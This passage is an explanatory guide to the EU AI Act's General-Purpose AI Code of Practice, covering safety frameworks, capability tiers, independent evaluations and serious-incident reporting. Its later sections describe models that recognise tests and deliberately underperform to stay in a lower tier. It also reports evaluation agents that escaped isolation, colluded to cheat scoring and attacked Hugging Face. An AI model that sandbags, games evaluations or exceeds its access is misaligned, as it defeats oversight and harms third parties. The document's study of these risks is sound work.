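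Companies publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercial secrets and details that would help attackers. The AI Office gets the Framework unredacted and the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires.

### Deadlines and updates

| | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
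| When it must be ready | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | By release |
| When the AI Office gets it | Within five business days of the company's final approval | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Regular review | An assessment at least every 12 months after release | An update at least every six months for the company's most capable models |
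| What forces an earlier review | Reasonable grounds to think that the Framework is no longer adequate, or that the company isn't following it | Reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds |
| When the AI Office gets an update | Within five business days of approval | Within five business days of approval |

A provider may send the full Model Report late only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The provider must still send an interim report without delay that gives its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the risk landscape.

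A company may have to update its Model Report early because of a serious incident, a near miss, a new tool, more inference compute or a better testing method that casts doubt on earlier results. If the company plans the change, it has to finish a new full assessment and update the report before customers get the changed model. The six-monthly update isn't necessary if the model hasn't changed or if the company will release a more capable one within a month.

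### Relief for similar models

Providers can skip some work for a model that is similar to one already judged safe. The older model, called a safe reference model, must either have been through the full cycle, with its Model Report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The provider needs detailed knowledge of that model, which it will normally have only if it developed the model itself. It must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable.

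The new model qualifies if the provider can't foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm, its scores on relevant benchmarks are at most negligibly higher than the older model's, and nothing else about it suggests a material increase in risk.

The provider judges similarity separately for each risk. If a new model is as safe as the old one on cyber offence but better at biology, the provider can skip external testing for cyber offence only. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates. It still has to write a Model Report explaining why it treats the two models as similar. If the older model later loses its status as a reference model, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

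The weak point is that a provider can use a model from before July 2025 as a reference even though the model never went through the Code's full cycle. This matters less as those models age, since few new models near the frontier will score as low.

Smaller companies get separate relief. They may cut the level of detail in their Model Reports to suit their size and capacity.

### A worked example

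Suppose a company notifies the Commission on 15 March 2027 that it will train its first model above the threshold, using 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and plans to release it on 1 September. It has to approve its Framework by 12 April and give the AI Office access to it within five business days of approval, so by 19 April at the latest.

The company defines two tiers for cyber offence:

| Tier | A model reaches it if, given only a goal, it can | Safeguards |
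|---|---|---|
| 1 | break into at least 50 of 100 simulated networks of ordinary companies | Filters for attack requests, account monitoring, identity checks for advanced security functions, stronger protection of the weights |
| 2 | find and exploit unknown flaws in at least 5 of 20 well-defended test systems | No general release of these abilities, with access only for vetted security teams |

As a safety margin, it treats a tier as reached at 80% of the score (40 networks for Tier 1 and 4 systems for Tier 2). It also accepts a Tier 1 model only if skilled testers trying to bypass its safeguards can break into no more than 10 of the 100 networks.

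The company tests the model after every 10^25 FLOP of training. The model breaks into 22 networks after the first stage and 43 after the second. The second result is below 50 but above 40, so the company treats the model as Tier 1 and strengthens the protection of the weights before resuming training.

The finished model breaks into 58 networks and exploits flaws in 2 well-defended systems, which puts it in Tier 1 and well below Tier 2. The company adds the remaining Tier 1 safeguards and repeats the identification, analysis and acceptance steps. This time the testers get into only 6 networks, so the cyber risk meets the company's criterion. If they had got into 30, the company would have had to improve the filters or restrict access before release. The company also needs an acceptable result for the other specified risks, any further risks it has found and all of them together.

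The Model Report gives all these scores and explains how the company ran the tests. It compares the 58 networks without safeguards to the 6 with them, and explains why 6 is acceptable. It also lists conditions that would undermine this conclusion, such as a published technique that reliably defeats the filters. The company sends the report to the AI Office by 1 September. If the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report by that date and the full one by 22 September.

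### Forecasting the next tier

For every risk with tiers, the company must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties. Companies can draw on surveys or forecast jointly with competitors.

Once the company in the example has a Tier 1 model, it has to forecast when it will reach Tier 2. If its models' score on the well-defended systems doubles every six months, a score of 2 in September 2027 becomes 4 in March 2028 and 5 about two months later. But two successes in 20 attempts is very little evidence, so a reasonable forecast would be a range, perhaps from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028.

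New tools can also make a forecast out of date. Suppose that in December 2027 the company tests a tool that lets the model work on a problem for several days, and the model's score rises to 4. The model now counts as Tier 2, three months ahead of the central forecast. Before offering the tool to customers, the company has to complete a new full assessment, put the Tier 2 safeguards in place and update the Model Report. It also needs to add a Tier 3 to its Framework, because the model has reached the highest existing tier.

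The forecasts give the AI Office time to prepare, for example by hiring cyber specialists. They also make the provider think about the next set of safeguards before it needs them. Signatories discussed the forecasts in March 2026. That July, the AI Office and the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, discussed how evidence of real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such evidence could also improve forecasts, since it may reveal abilities that customers have found but the company's testers haven't.

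### Who is responsible inside the company

The Framework has to assign four responsibilities. Samwald and colleagues give examples of who could hold them:

| Responsibility | Task | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise the company's risk management | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks from day to day, including incidents | The head of research or head of product |
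| Support and monitoring | Help with risk management, check on it and carry out risk assessments | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the system works | The head of internal audit |

A company that allocates responsibilities this way, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met the requirement to define them clearly. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. In the worked example, the head of product might want to release the model on 1 September, while the chief risk officer has to judge whether 6 networks out of 100 is acceptable. Someone who held both jobs would have a strong reason to judge it acceptable so that the release could go ahead.

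The people responsible also need enough staff, money, information and compute, and the company has to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture include staff who feel able to raise concerns and managers who don't retaliate against employees who report risks to the authorities.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, examines how to interpret these rules based on their ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose, and compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they need the most clarification. It offers priorities for all three parts of the commitment and a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities. A company that drew up its structure in 2025 should compare that structure with the checklist at its next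 annual Framework assessment.

### Who signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the Code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list doesn't show which signatories signed the safety chapter. That chapter is optional for companies that don't have or plan a model with systemic risk, so a small company on the list may not have a Framework.

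xAI signed only the safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it has to show by other means that it complies with Article 53. According to Outlook Business, xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful.

Meta declined to sign. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, and none of the three was on the Commission's list in September.

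Non-signatories don't have to write a document called a Framework or follow the Code's deadlines, but Article 55 still applies to their models with systemic risk, and these providers have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. GovAI's technical report *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) notes that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives. A non-signatory would therefore be wise to show what it does in place of each measure in the Code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, so refusing to sign may create more work than it saves.

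### OpenAI's framework compared with the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the company's Safety and Security Framework under the Code. It also serves as OpenAI's safety framework under California law.

| The Code requires | OpenAI's public summary |
|---|---|
| Tiers for all four specified risks | Three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation |
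| Measurable tiers | Descriptions and examples of abilities, without test scores |
| A safety margin | OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out |
| Safeguards for each tier | A general account of safety mitigations that doesn't tie them to particular tiers |
| Forecasts of higher tiers | No dates in the descriptions of the tiers |

Some of these gaps may exist only in the summary. The AI Office receives the full Framework, which could contain the missing scores, safeguards and forecasts.

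The lack of tiers for manipulation is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not yet for this one. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, since influence campaigns depend on how people use a model. It may well be right, but the Code requires tiers for every specified risk, and monitoring doesn't replace them.

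The cyber tiers in the May document have a different problem, because OpenAI's Astra model may already be in the highest one, Tier 3. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold in its older Preparedness Framework. With suitable tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which is very close to OpenAI's description of Tier 3. If it is in Tier 3, the Code requires a fourth tier that it hasn't reached, which might concern the ability to carry out many such attacks at once.

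OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so changes to it are likely to affect OpenAI's EU document too. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework as Astra approached the critical threshold, OpenAI's highest cyber tier. This was only about three months after the May document came out.

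### Should providers set their own tiers?

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions it has little power over. Some choices that look technical are judgements about which mistakes are worse. For example, when Astra refused a request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Martino Lena finds this defensible, but a company that counted refusals as failures could place the same model in a lower tier.

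Providers also have a financial reason to set tiers high. Constantin put the extra compute for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and a company can delay such costs while its models stay below the tier that requires the safeguard. In the worked example, setting Tier 1 at 75 networks would have put the line at 60 after the safety margin, and the same model, which scored 58, would have needed none of the Tier 1 safeguards.

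Defenders of the Code can reply that the AI Office doesn't have to accept a provider's choice of tiers. The provider must justify them, and they must be "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, and the AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests and request corrective measures. It also sees the Frameworks of all the signatories, so it can ask one provider why its first tier begins where a competitor's second tier does.

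It makes sense for providers to draft the tiers first, since they know their models best and can revise a tier faster than the Commission can amend a law. The compute threshold shows how quickly a fixed number can become outdated. But while the AI Office can easily challenge an obvious fault, such as the missing tier for manipulation, it has no agreed scale for settling close calls, such as whether Tier 1 should begin at 50 networks or 75. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) similarly criticises the Code for giving too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into working risk management.

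Timing also weakens the AI Office's position. It can receive an updated Framework as little as a week before a release, and the Model Report on the day of release. If the Office has agreed to a late report, the interim version gives the company's reasons for proceeding, but the full test results can arrive three weeks after customers start using the model. An evaluation unit of 36 people would struggle to examine several companies' tiers in that time.

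Making the reports easier to compare would help, and would not require the Commission to write the tiers itself. GovAI found that providers' biological risk tests use different methods, baselines and formats. It recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps someone carry out biological work, and wants companies to link each capability threshold to a named response. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which companies make judgements of this kind, so that each company has to state and explain its choices. Companies could still set their tiers at different levels, but a provider that put Tier 1 at 75 networks would have to justify that number when competitors had chosen 50.

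## Testing models and checking the tests independently

A provider can put a model in the right tier only if its tests measure the model's abilities accurately. If a model can break into 58 of 100 simulated networks but in a weak test breaks into only 30, the provider will choose too low a tier and leave out safeguards the model needs. The Code of Practice therefore sets out how good the tests must be and when outsiders must run some of them.

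### Evaluations, audits, conformity assessments and certificates

People often confuse four kinds of check, only one of which EU law clearly requires for models:

| Check | What it establishes | Required for a GPAI model with systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | What a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards work | Yes |
| Audit of the provider's processes | Whether the company has adequate procedures and follows them | No independent audit, though the Code asks for some assurance |
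| Conformity assessment | Whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before it reaches the market | No |
| Certification | Whether a product or management system meets set requirements, as an independent body formally confirms | No |

Conformity assessments belong to the use-based part of the Act. A company that builds a CV sorter on someone else's large model has to carry out a conformity assessment for the sorter, but nobody has to carry one out for the model. The makers of most Annex III systems do their own assessments. For some other high-risk systems, an independent organisation called a notified body does the assessment and issues a certificate.

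A model provider can choose to get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers how the company manages its work, so it doesn't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

The Code's closest equivalent to an audit is the annual Framework assessment, in which the company checks whether its procedures are adequate, lists any cases in which it didn't follow them and plans corrections. The company also needs internal assurance, but it needs external assurance only "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared company frameworks and found that some mentioned neither internal nor external audits. By contrast, the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to have an independent audit every year.

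Article 55 requires model evaluations without specifying who must conduct them, and recital 114 mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The firm requirement for outside evaluators therefore comes from the Code. However, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls their involvement a key element and traces it to Article 55 itself. A non-signatory that relies only on its own staff should expect to justify that choice.

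### What counts as a good evaluation

The Code's full testing requirements apply to complete risk assessments, such as the one before release, and not to the lighter tests during training. Samwald and colleagues require three qualities:

- **Internal validity.** The result is accurate for the conditions of the test. For example, testers use enough tasks and make sure the model didn't see the answers in training.
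- **External validity.** The result is a good guide to what the model does outside the test, so testers document how their set-up differs from the real world.
- **Reproducibility.** Other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The worked example of cyber tiers shows why the number of tasks matters. The model exploited flaws in 2 of 20 well-defended systems, and Tier 2 began at 5 of 20, or 25%. If the 20 systems are a random sample of similar targets, a 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 3% to 30%. The upper end is above the threshold, so the model could still belong in Tier 2. If the model had succeeded on 20 of 200 systems, the interval would be about 7% to 15%, well below the threshold.

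Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model that has the skill for a task may still fail because it refuses the request, lacks a tool or runs out of time. The Code requires testers to be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers in the risk scenario. If those attackers are skilled programmers with good software, a test in which the model answers single questions without tools is too weak. Testers can give the model more inference compute or better tools, train it further, or use a version that doesn't refuse requests. They must also reproduce the kinds of product in which the provider expects people to use the model.

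The Code requires companies to go beyond a fixed list of tasks and do open-ended testing to find behaviour that nobody predicted. If a company relies on a safeguard to make a risk acceptable, testers have to try to defeat that safeguard.

The testing team needs technical skill and knowledge of the risk, so a biological evaluation needs biologists as well as machine learning engineers. The Code gives examples of suitable qualifications, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Teams also need enough compute to repeat their tests, and engineers to fix bugs that make a model look weaker than it is.

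The provider must leave a record that others can check. Its Model Report must cover the results, the methods, and the access and resources the testers had. The AI Office can ask for more samples of inputs and outputs than the report contains, and the provider must keep detailed documentation for at least ten years after release.

Governments outside the EU have reached similar conclusions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the EU, Japan and the United States, issued guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists principles such as reporting enough detail for others to replicate the results and checking test transcripts for problems even when resources are limited.

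### What public benchmarks leave out

Providers could avoid much of this work if public benchmarks already covered the risks in the Code. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to see which of the abilities and tendencies on the Code's list they test. Five are benchmarks that large American developers commonly report, including tests of general knowledge, social bias and truthfulness. The sixth is Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions.

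A language model sorted the questions. To check its accuracy, experts labelled 597 questions by hand, and the researchers chose the model that agreed with them best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies. The counts were very uneven:

| Ability or tendency | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Making up information | 104,640 |
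| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber abilities | 31 |
| CBRN abilities | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Some of the larger counts are misleading. The model classed 9,502 questions as tests of handling images, sound and other kinds of input, but most only describe something visual in words.

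The study is weaker evidence about what companies test. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and biosecurity tests that OpenAI and Anthropic reported using. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests from specialists. Their corpus appears to include about 100,000 practice questions distributed with MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark whose test has about 14,000 questions, so the proportions are unreliable. Their list also omits the ability to seriously infringe fundamental rights, one of the 14 abilities in the Code.

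These details don't affect their main conclusion that a provider can't use the general benchmarks companies usually publish to show that a model is safe on cyber offence or loss of control. The Code already requires more than such benchmarks in a full assessment. The limits of benchmarks matter more when a provider uses light ones to show that a new model is similar to an older one and therefore needs no outside testing.

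### How much testing is enough

Good tests are expensive, and EU law doesn't allow the Commission to demand more than is proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains how regulators could apply this principle to AI models. It makes a policy argument with an illustrative case and reports no new measurements. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) identifies 11 of the paper's 22 authors as staff of the AI Office or the Joint Research Centre, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

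It turns the three legal steps of proportionality into questions about a test:

1. **Suitability.** Does the test provide enough information about the risk? It should be realistic, specific to the risk, scientifically rigorous and able to detect meaningful differences in performance.
2. **Necessity.** Could another test provide at least as much information with less burden? Burden includes money, compute and staff time, as well as interference with the provider's business.
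3. **Balance.** Does the burden clearly outweigh the value of the information?

The case concerns an attacker who uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. Mougan and colleagues compare three published tests for it:

| Test | Design | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw | Lowest |
| BountyBench | Sets more realistic tasks from several stages of an attack | Higher, because testers must set up several systems |
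| CyberGym | Uses a larger and more varied set of flaws, which gives firmer statistics | Apparently the highest |

All three tests can pass the necessity step, because each can provide a level of information that the others can't provide more cheaply. The AI Office could ask for HonestCyberEval first and require the more demanding tests only if it saw signs of higher risk. A model that can't exploit a flaw even when testers show it where to look is unlikely to find one unaided.

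Testing in stages would save testers a lot of unnecessary work on weak models. But failing a simple first test is reassuring only if the model lacks the ability being tested. A model that refuses the task, lacks the right tools or deliberately underperforms would also fail, and it would then never be given the better test. Testers therefore need to draw out the model's full ability at the first stage too, which adds work to that stage.

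Mougan and colleagues do not specify how much information is enough and accept that the final choice requires judgement. In a dispute, a provider might use their argument to object that CyberGym is excessive for a model that clearly failed an easier test. The AI Office could use the same argument to reply that the precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, favours testing until the risk estimate is reliable. They also suggest giving less weight to difficulties a provider has created for itself, which might include a release date that leaves no time for testing.

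### When a provider needs an outside evaluator

Signatories of the Code's safety chapter must have outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies. The evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models, protect information properly and agree to keep commercial secrets. They also must not depend on the provider financially or operationally, or let it control their conclusions.

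The provider can't store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, because it could otherwise learn the test questions and train the model to pass. The Future of Life Institute (2026) discusses a draft rule that would let the Commission require providers to disable logging during the Commission's own evaluations.

The first exception covers models similar to a safe reference model. A provider could misuse it by choosing benchmarks that don't measure the improvement that matters, or by dismissing a series of small improvements. Suppose each of five successive models scores 2 points higher than the one before on a cyber benchmark, and the provider treats every increase as minor. The last model is then 10 points better than the original reference model, but no outsider has tested any of the five. The Code doesn't clearly prevent this, because a new model can become a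 reference model after a full assessment. Requiring a comparison with the last model that outsiders tested would solve the problem.

The other exception applies if the provider can't find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint one, it has to explain this in the Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how much extra caution this requires. A provider that wanted to avoid scrutiny could offer a low fee, a few days' access or a contract that lets it block publication, and then report that no suitable evaluator had accepted. The AI Office could discourage this by asking to see the terms of the call and the applications the provider rejected.

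Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and the written reasoning of both, if available. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow rules on matters such as user data and responsible disclosure, and they normally can't delay publication of the results by more than 30 business days. These evaluators don't rely on a fee from the provider, so their results are a useful check on the tests it paid for. The exception for similar models also applies here.

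### How much access evaluators get

The Code asks providers to give evaluators adequate access but doesn't define it precisely. In 2025, outside evaluators had only about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three access levels (AL) to make such arrangements easier to compare:

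| Level | What evaluators can do | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts, read answers and reasoning, turn off filters and use versions without refusals | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also train the model further and see the probabilities of possible next tokens | At least 20 business days | Models with much greater capabilities |
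| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal calculations | More than 20 business days | Cases where the release depends on the result |

Evaluators also get more information at higher levels. At AL1, for example, the provider tells them whether its own tests gave conflicting results, and at AL3 it gives them its full internal reports.

Evaluators with greater access to a model can produce better evidence. If they can see token probabilities, they need fewer runs to estimate how often the model succeeds, and further training can uncover abilities hidden by its refusals. But evaluators could also use token probabilities to work out parts of the model's design, or leak a way around its filters. Charnock and colleagues think providers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, using confidentiality agreements and giving evaluators accounts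 that expire. Longer evaluations may also become outdated, because the provider may change the model so much in four weeks that the results no longer describe the released version.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the Code because they believe it matches current best practice. That minimum may be too low, because a recital in the Code says that appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Charnock and colleagues equate the state of the art with AL2, which they think providers could offer today. They relied on public information about existing arrangements, so some evaluators may already have better access than they found.

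### Who counts as qualified and independent

A provider normally chooses and pays its pre-release evaluator, so an evaluator that reports bad results may not be hired again. The Code rules out financial dependence but doesn't say, for example, whether an evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one provider is dependent on it.

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited people and organisations with experience of high-quality evaluations or a strong record in AI governance. The AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended an online workshop on 15 July. The Commission reports that the experts responded positively overall but raised concerns, asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management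 independence. The workshop report, published on 21 October, sets out the AI Office's current views, which may change.

A good score would help the AI Office judge how much weight to give an evaluator's results, but it would not be a certificate or a licence to test models. Publishing the criteria would let providers avoid paying for a test whose results the AI Office later discounts, and would make it harder for them to claim that no qualified evaluator exists. The proposal doesn't cover the scientific panel or the experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations.

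Strict criteria could make qualified evaluators even harder to find. More than 70 organisations took part in an AI Office workshop on evaluation in December 2024, according to the European Commission, but far fewer may have the skills to test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks. If 30 models needed outside tests for all four specified risks and 20 organisations shared the work equally, each organisation would do six evaluations. If an evaluation took 20 business days, one team would need about half a year to do all six in sequence. The exception for similar models would reduce this work, but several providers might also need the same specialists in the same month.

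Evaluators' financial dependence on providers is easier to address than the shortage of skills. The Code already mentions contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies. Contracts could also set the fee and publication rights before testing begins, and the AI Office could give a lower score to evaluators that earn most of their income from one provider. Evaluators would be more independent if they were paid from a common fund and chosen by someone other than the provider, but neither the Act nor the Code creates such a fund.

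### Models that recognise a test

Even a qualified and independent evaluator can get the wrong answer if the model behaves differently during tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo, an outside evaluator of Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised this concern about the model's low rate of deception. If a model deceives users in 5% of real tasks but recognises four out of five tests and behaves honestly in those, its measured rate of deception will be only 1%.

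A model could also deliberately do badly on a capability test, which might keep it in a lower tier. The Code includes this behaviour in its definition of deception and requires testers to use methods that minimise the risk of it. They can make tests look more like ordinary work, read the model's written reasoning, or train it further to see whether hidden abilities appear. With white-box access, they can also look for internal patterns that suggest the model is holding back.

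None of these methods is conclusive. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Providers should therefore compare test results with the model's behaviour in real use and allow a larger safety margin if the two differ.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

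The AI Office is considering embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators have access similar to an employee's, for an extended period, to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents. This would show outsiders more than a short test before release does. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 announces an online workshop on the subject in January 2027.

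Embedded evaluators could study models used only inside the company and check a Model Report's claims against logs and incident records. They could also see how a model behaves in everyday work, where there are fewer signs of a test. Their work would combine model evaluation with part of an audit, which the Code otherwise leaves mostly to the company.

Working closely with a provider for months also threatens their independence. Evaluators may adopt their colleagues' assumptions or hope for a job at the company. The European Commission suggests discussing cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators as safeguards. It also asks:

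- whether evaluators should get access to training data, monitoring systems and advance notice of new training methods;
- how to settle disputes about what they may examine;
- how to assess evaluators whose earlier work is confidential, and whether a regulator should grade them;
- when a provider may delay or redact their findings, and whether they can publish what access it refused.

Publication rights are especially important because a provider could otherwise make a bad report look good by removing findings without saying so. The Commission raises the possibility of marking each redaction in a report and stating whether it affects the conclusions. This would protect trade secrets while letting readers see how much they can rely on the report.

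Neither the Act nor the Code explicitly requires embedded evaluations. But the Code requires model evaluations to be at least state of the art, so if leading providers adopt embedded evaluations and they prove more reliable, the AI Office could come to expect them without any change in the law.

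## Reporting serious incidents

The duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55(1)(c), covers dangers that appear only after testing ends or because a test goes wrong. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### What counts as a serious incident

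Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it causes any of these harms, even indirectly:

- someone's death or serious damage to their health;
- serious disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that can't be reversed;
- a breach of duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition refers to AI systems, but Article 55 regulates models. A model usually causes harm only as part of a system, often one that another company built. Suppose a hospital uses a tool that summarises patient records with a licensed language model. The model leaves an allergy out of a summary, a doctor prescribes the wrong drug and the patient ends up in intensive care. The tool malfunctioned because of a fault in the model. Because the definition covers harm that a system causes indirectly,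 the model's provider has to report the incident. The toolmaker may also have to file a separate report if its product is a high-risk system, once the rules for such systems apply.

Deliberate misuse meets the definition of a serious incident less clearly. If criminals use a model to shut down a water company's pumps, the model may have worked as designed. But the definition covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction, and the only test in the Code of Practice is whether the model's involvement led to the harm.

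The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. For example, the category on fundamental rights doesn't contain the word "serious". Read literally, it could cover a chatbot that unlawfully reveals one person's address, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers incident reporting for high-risk systems, not the duty in Article 55(1)(c), so model providers can borrow its reasoning but can't rely on it.

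### Finding incidents

Signatories of the Code's safety chapter must actively look for incidents, through their own monitoring of released models and by checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell downstream companies, users and others how to report incidents to them and, where a channel exists, to the authorities. They keep the records for at least five years.

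Outsiders were nonetheless the first to reveal several of the incidents that became public in 2026. One reason, according to Küsters in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, is that raising a useful alarm among millions of records is much harder than finding a relevant passage afterwards. OpenAI could read its models' written reasoning, and some of it showed that the models recognised their actions as illegitimate, but the first signs that staff could act on came from data about OpenAI's infrastructure.

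### Deadlines and contents

The Act requires a report "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The Code sets a deadline for each kind of harm, except in exceptional circumstances:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a copy of the model's weights leaving the provider's control | 5 days |
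| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonably likely causal link is enough. If the provider learns on 3 May that its model probably contributed to the hospital patient's injury, it has until 18 May to report. The duty to look for incidents matters because a company that monitors its models poorly may learn of them later and so get later deadlines.

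The Code requires up to three kinds of report:

| Report | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| First | By the deadline for the harm | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model involved, evidence of its involvement, the provider's response and any action it recommends to the authorities |
| Interim | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved | Updates and any further information now available |
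| Final | Within 60 days of the incident's resolution | All of the above, an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses |

The root-cause analysis describes the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. If a provider doesn't know something yet, it says so in the report. On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a reporting template whose fields follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission has said that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

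A provider that hasn't signed the Code only has to report serious incidents "without undue delay". But it would find it hard to justify waiting three weeks to report a cyberattack when signatories have five days.

The Act is less clear about when a provider must also inform national authorities. Article 55 requires this "as appropriate". *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* (ai-act-law.eu) mentions the Commission and national authorities together without that qualification, but recitals help to interpret a law and don't create duties of their own. A sensible approach is to send a copy of the report to the authorities of any member state where the harm occurred, especially if they need to act on it. Other laws have separate deadlines. For example, a company normally has 72 hours to tell a data protection authority about a breach of personal data.

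### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a US company that runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, is the most detailed independent account of the attack on the company.

On 8 July, OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they began looking for ways to cheat the automated scoring. On 11 July, some of them began to attack Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually took part. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather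 than to steal the answers.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in their experiments. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR stated that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. The figures are approximate because the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

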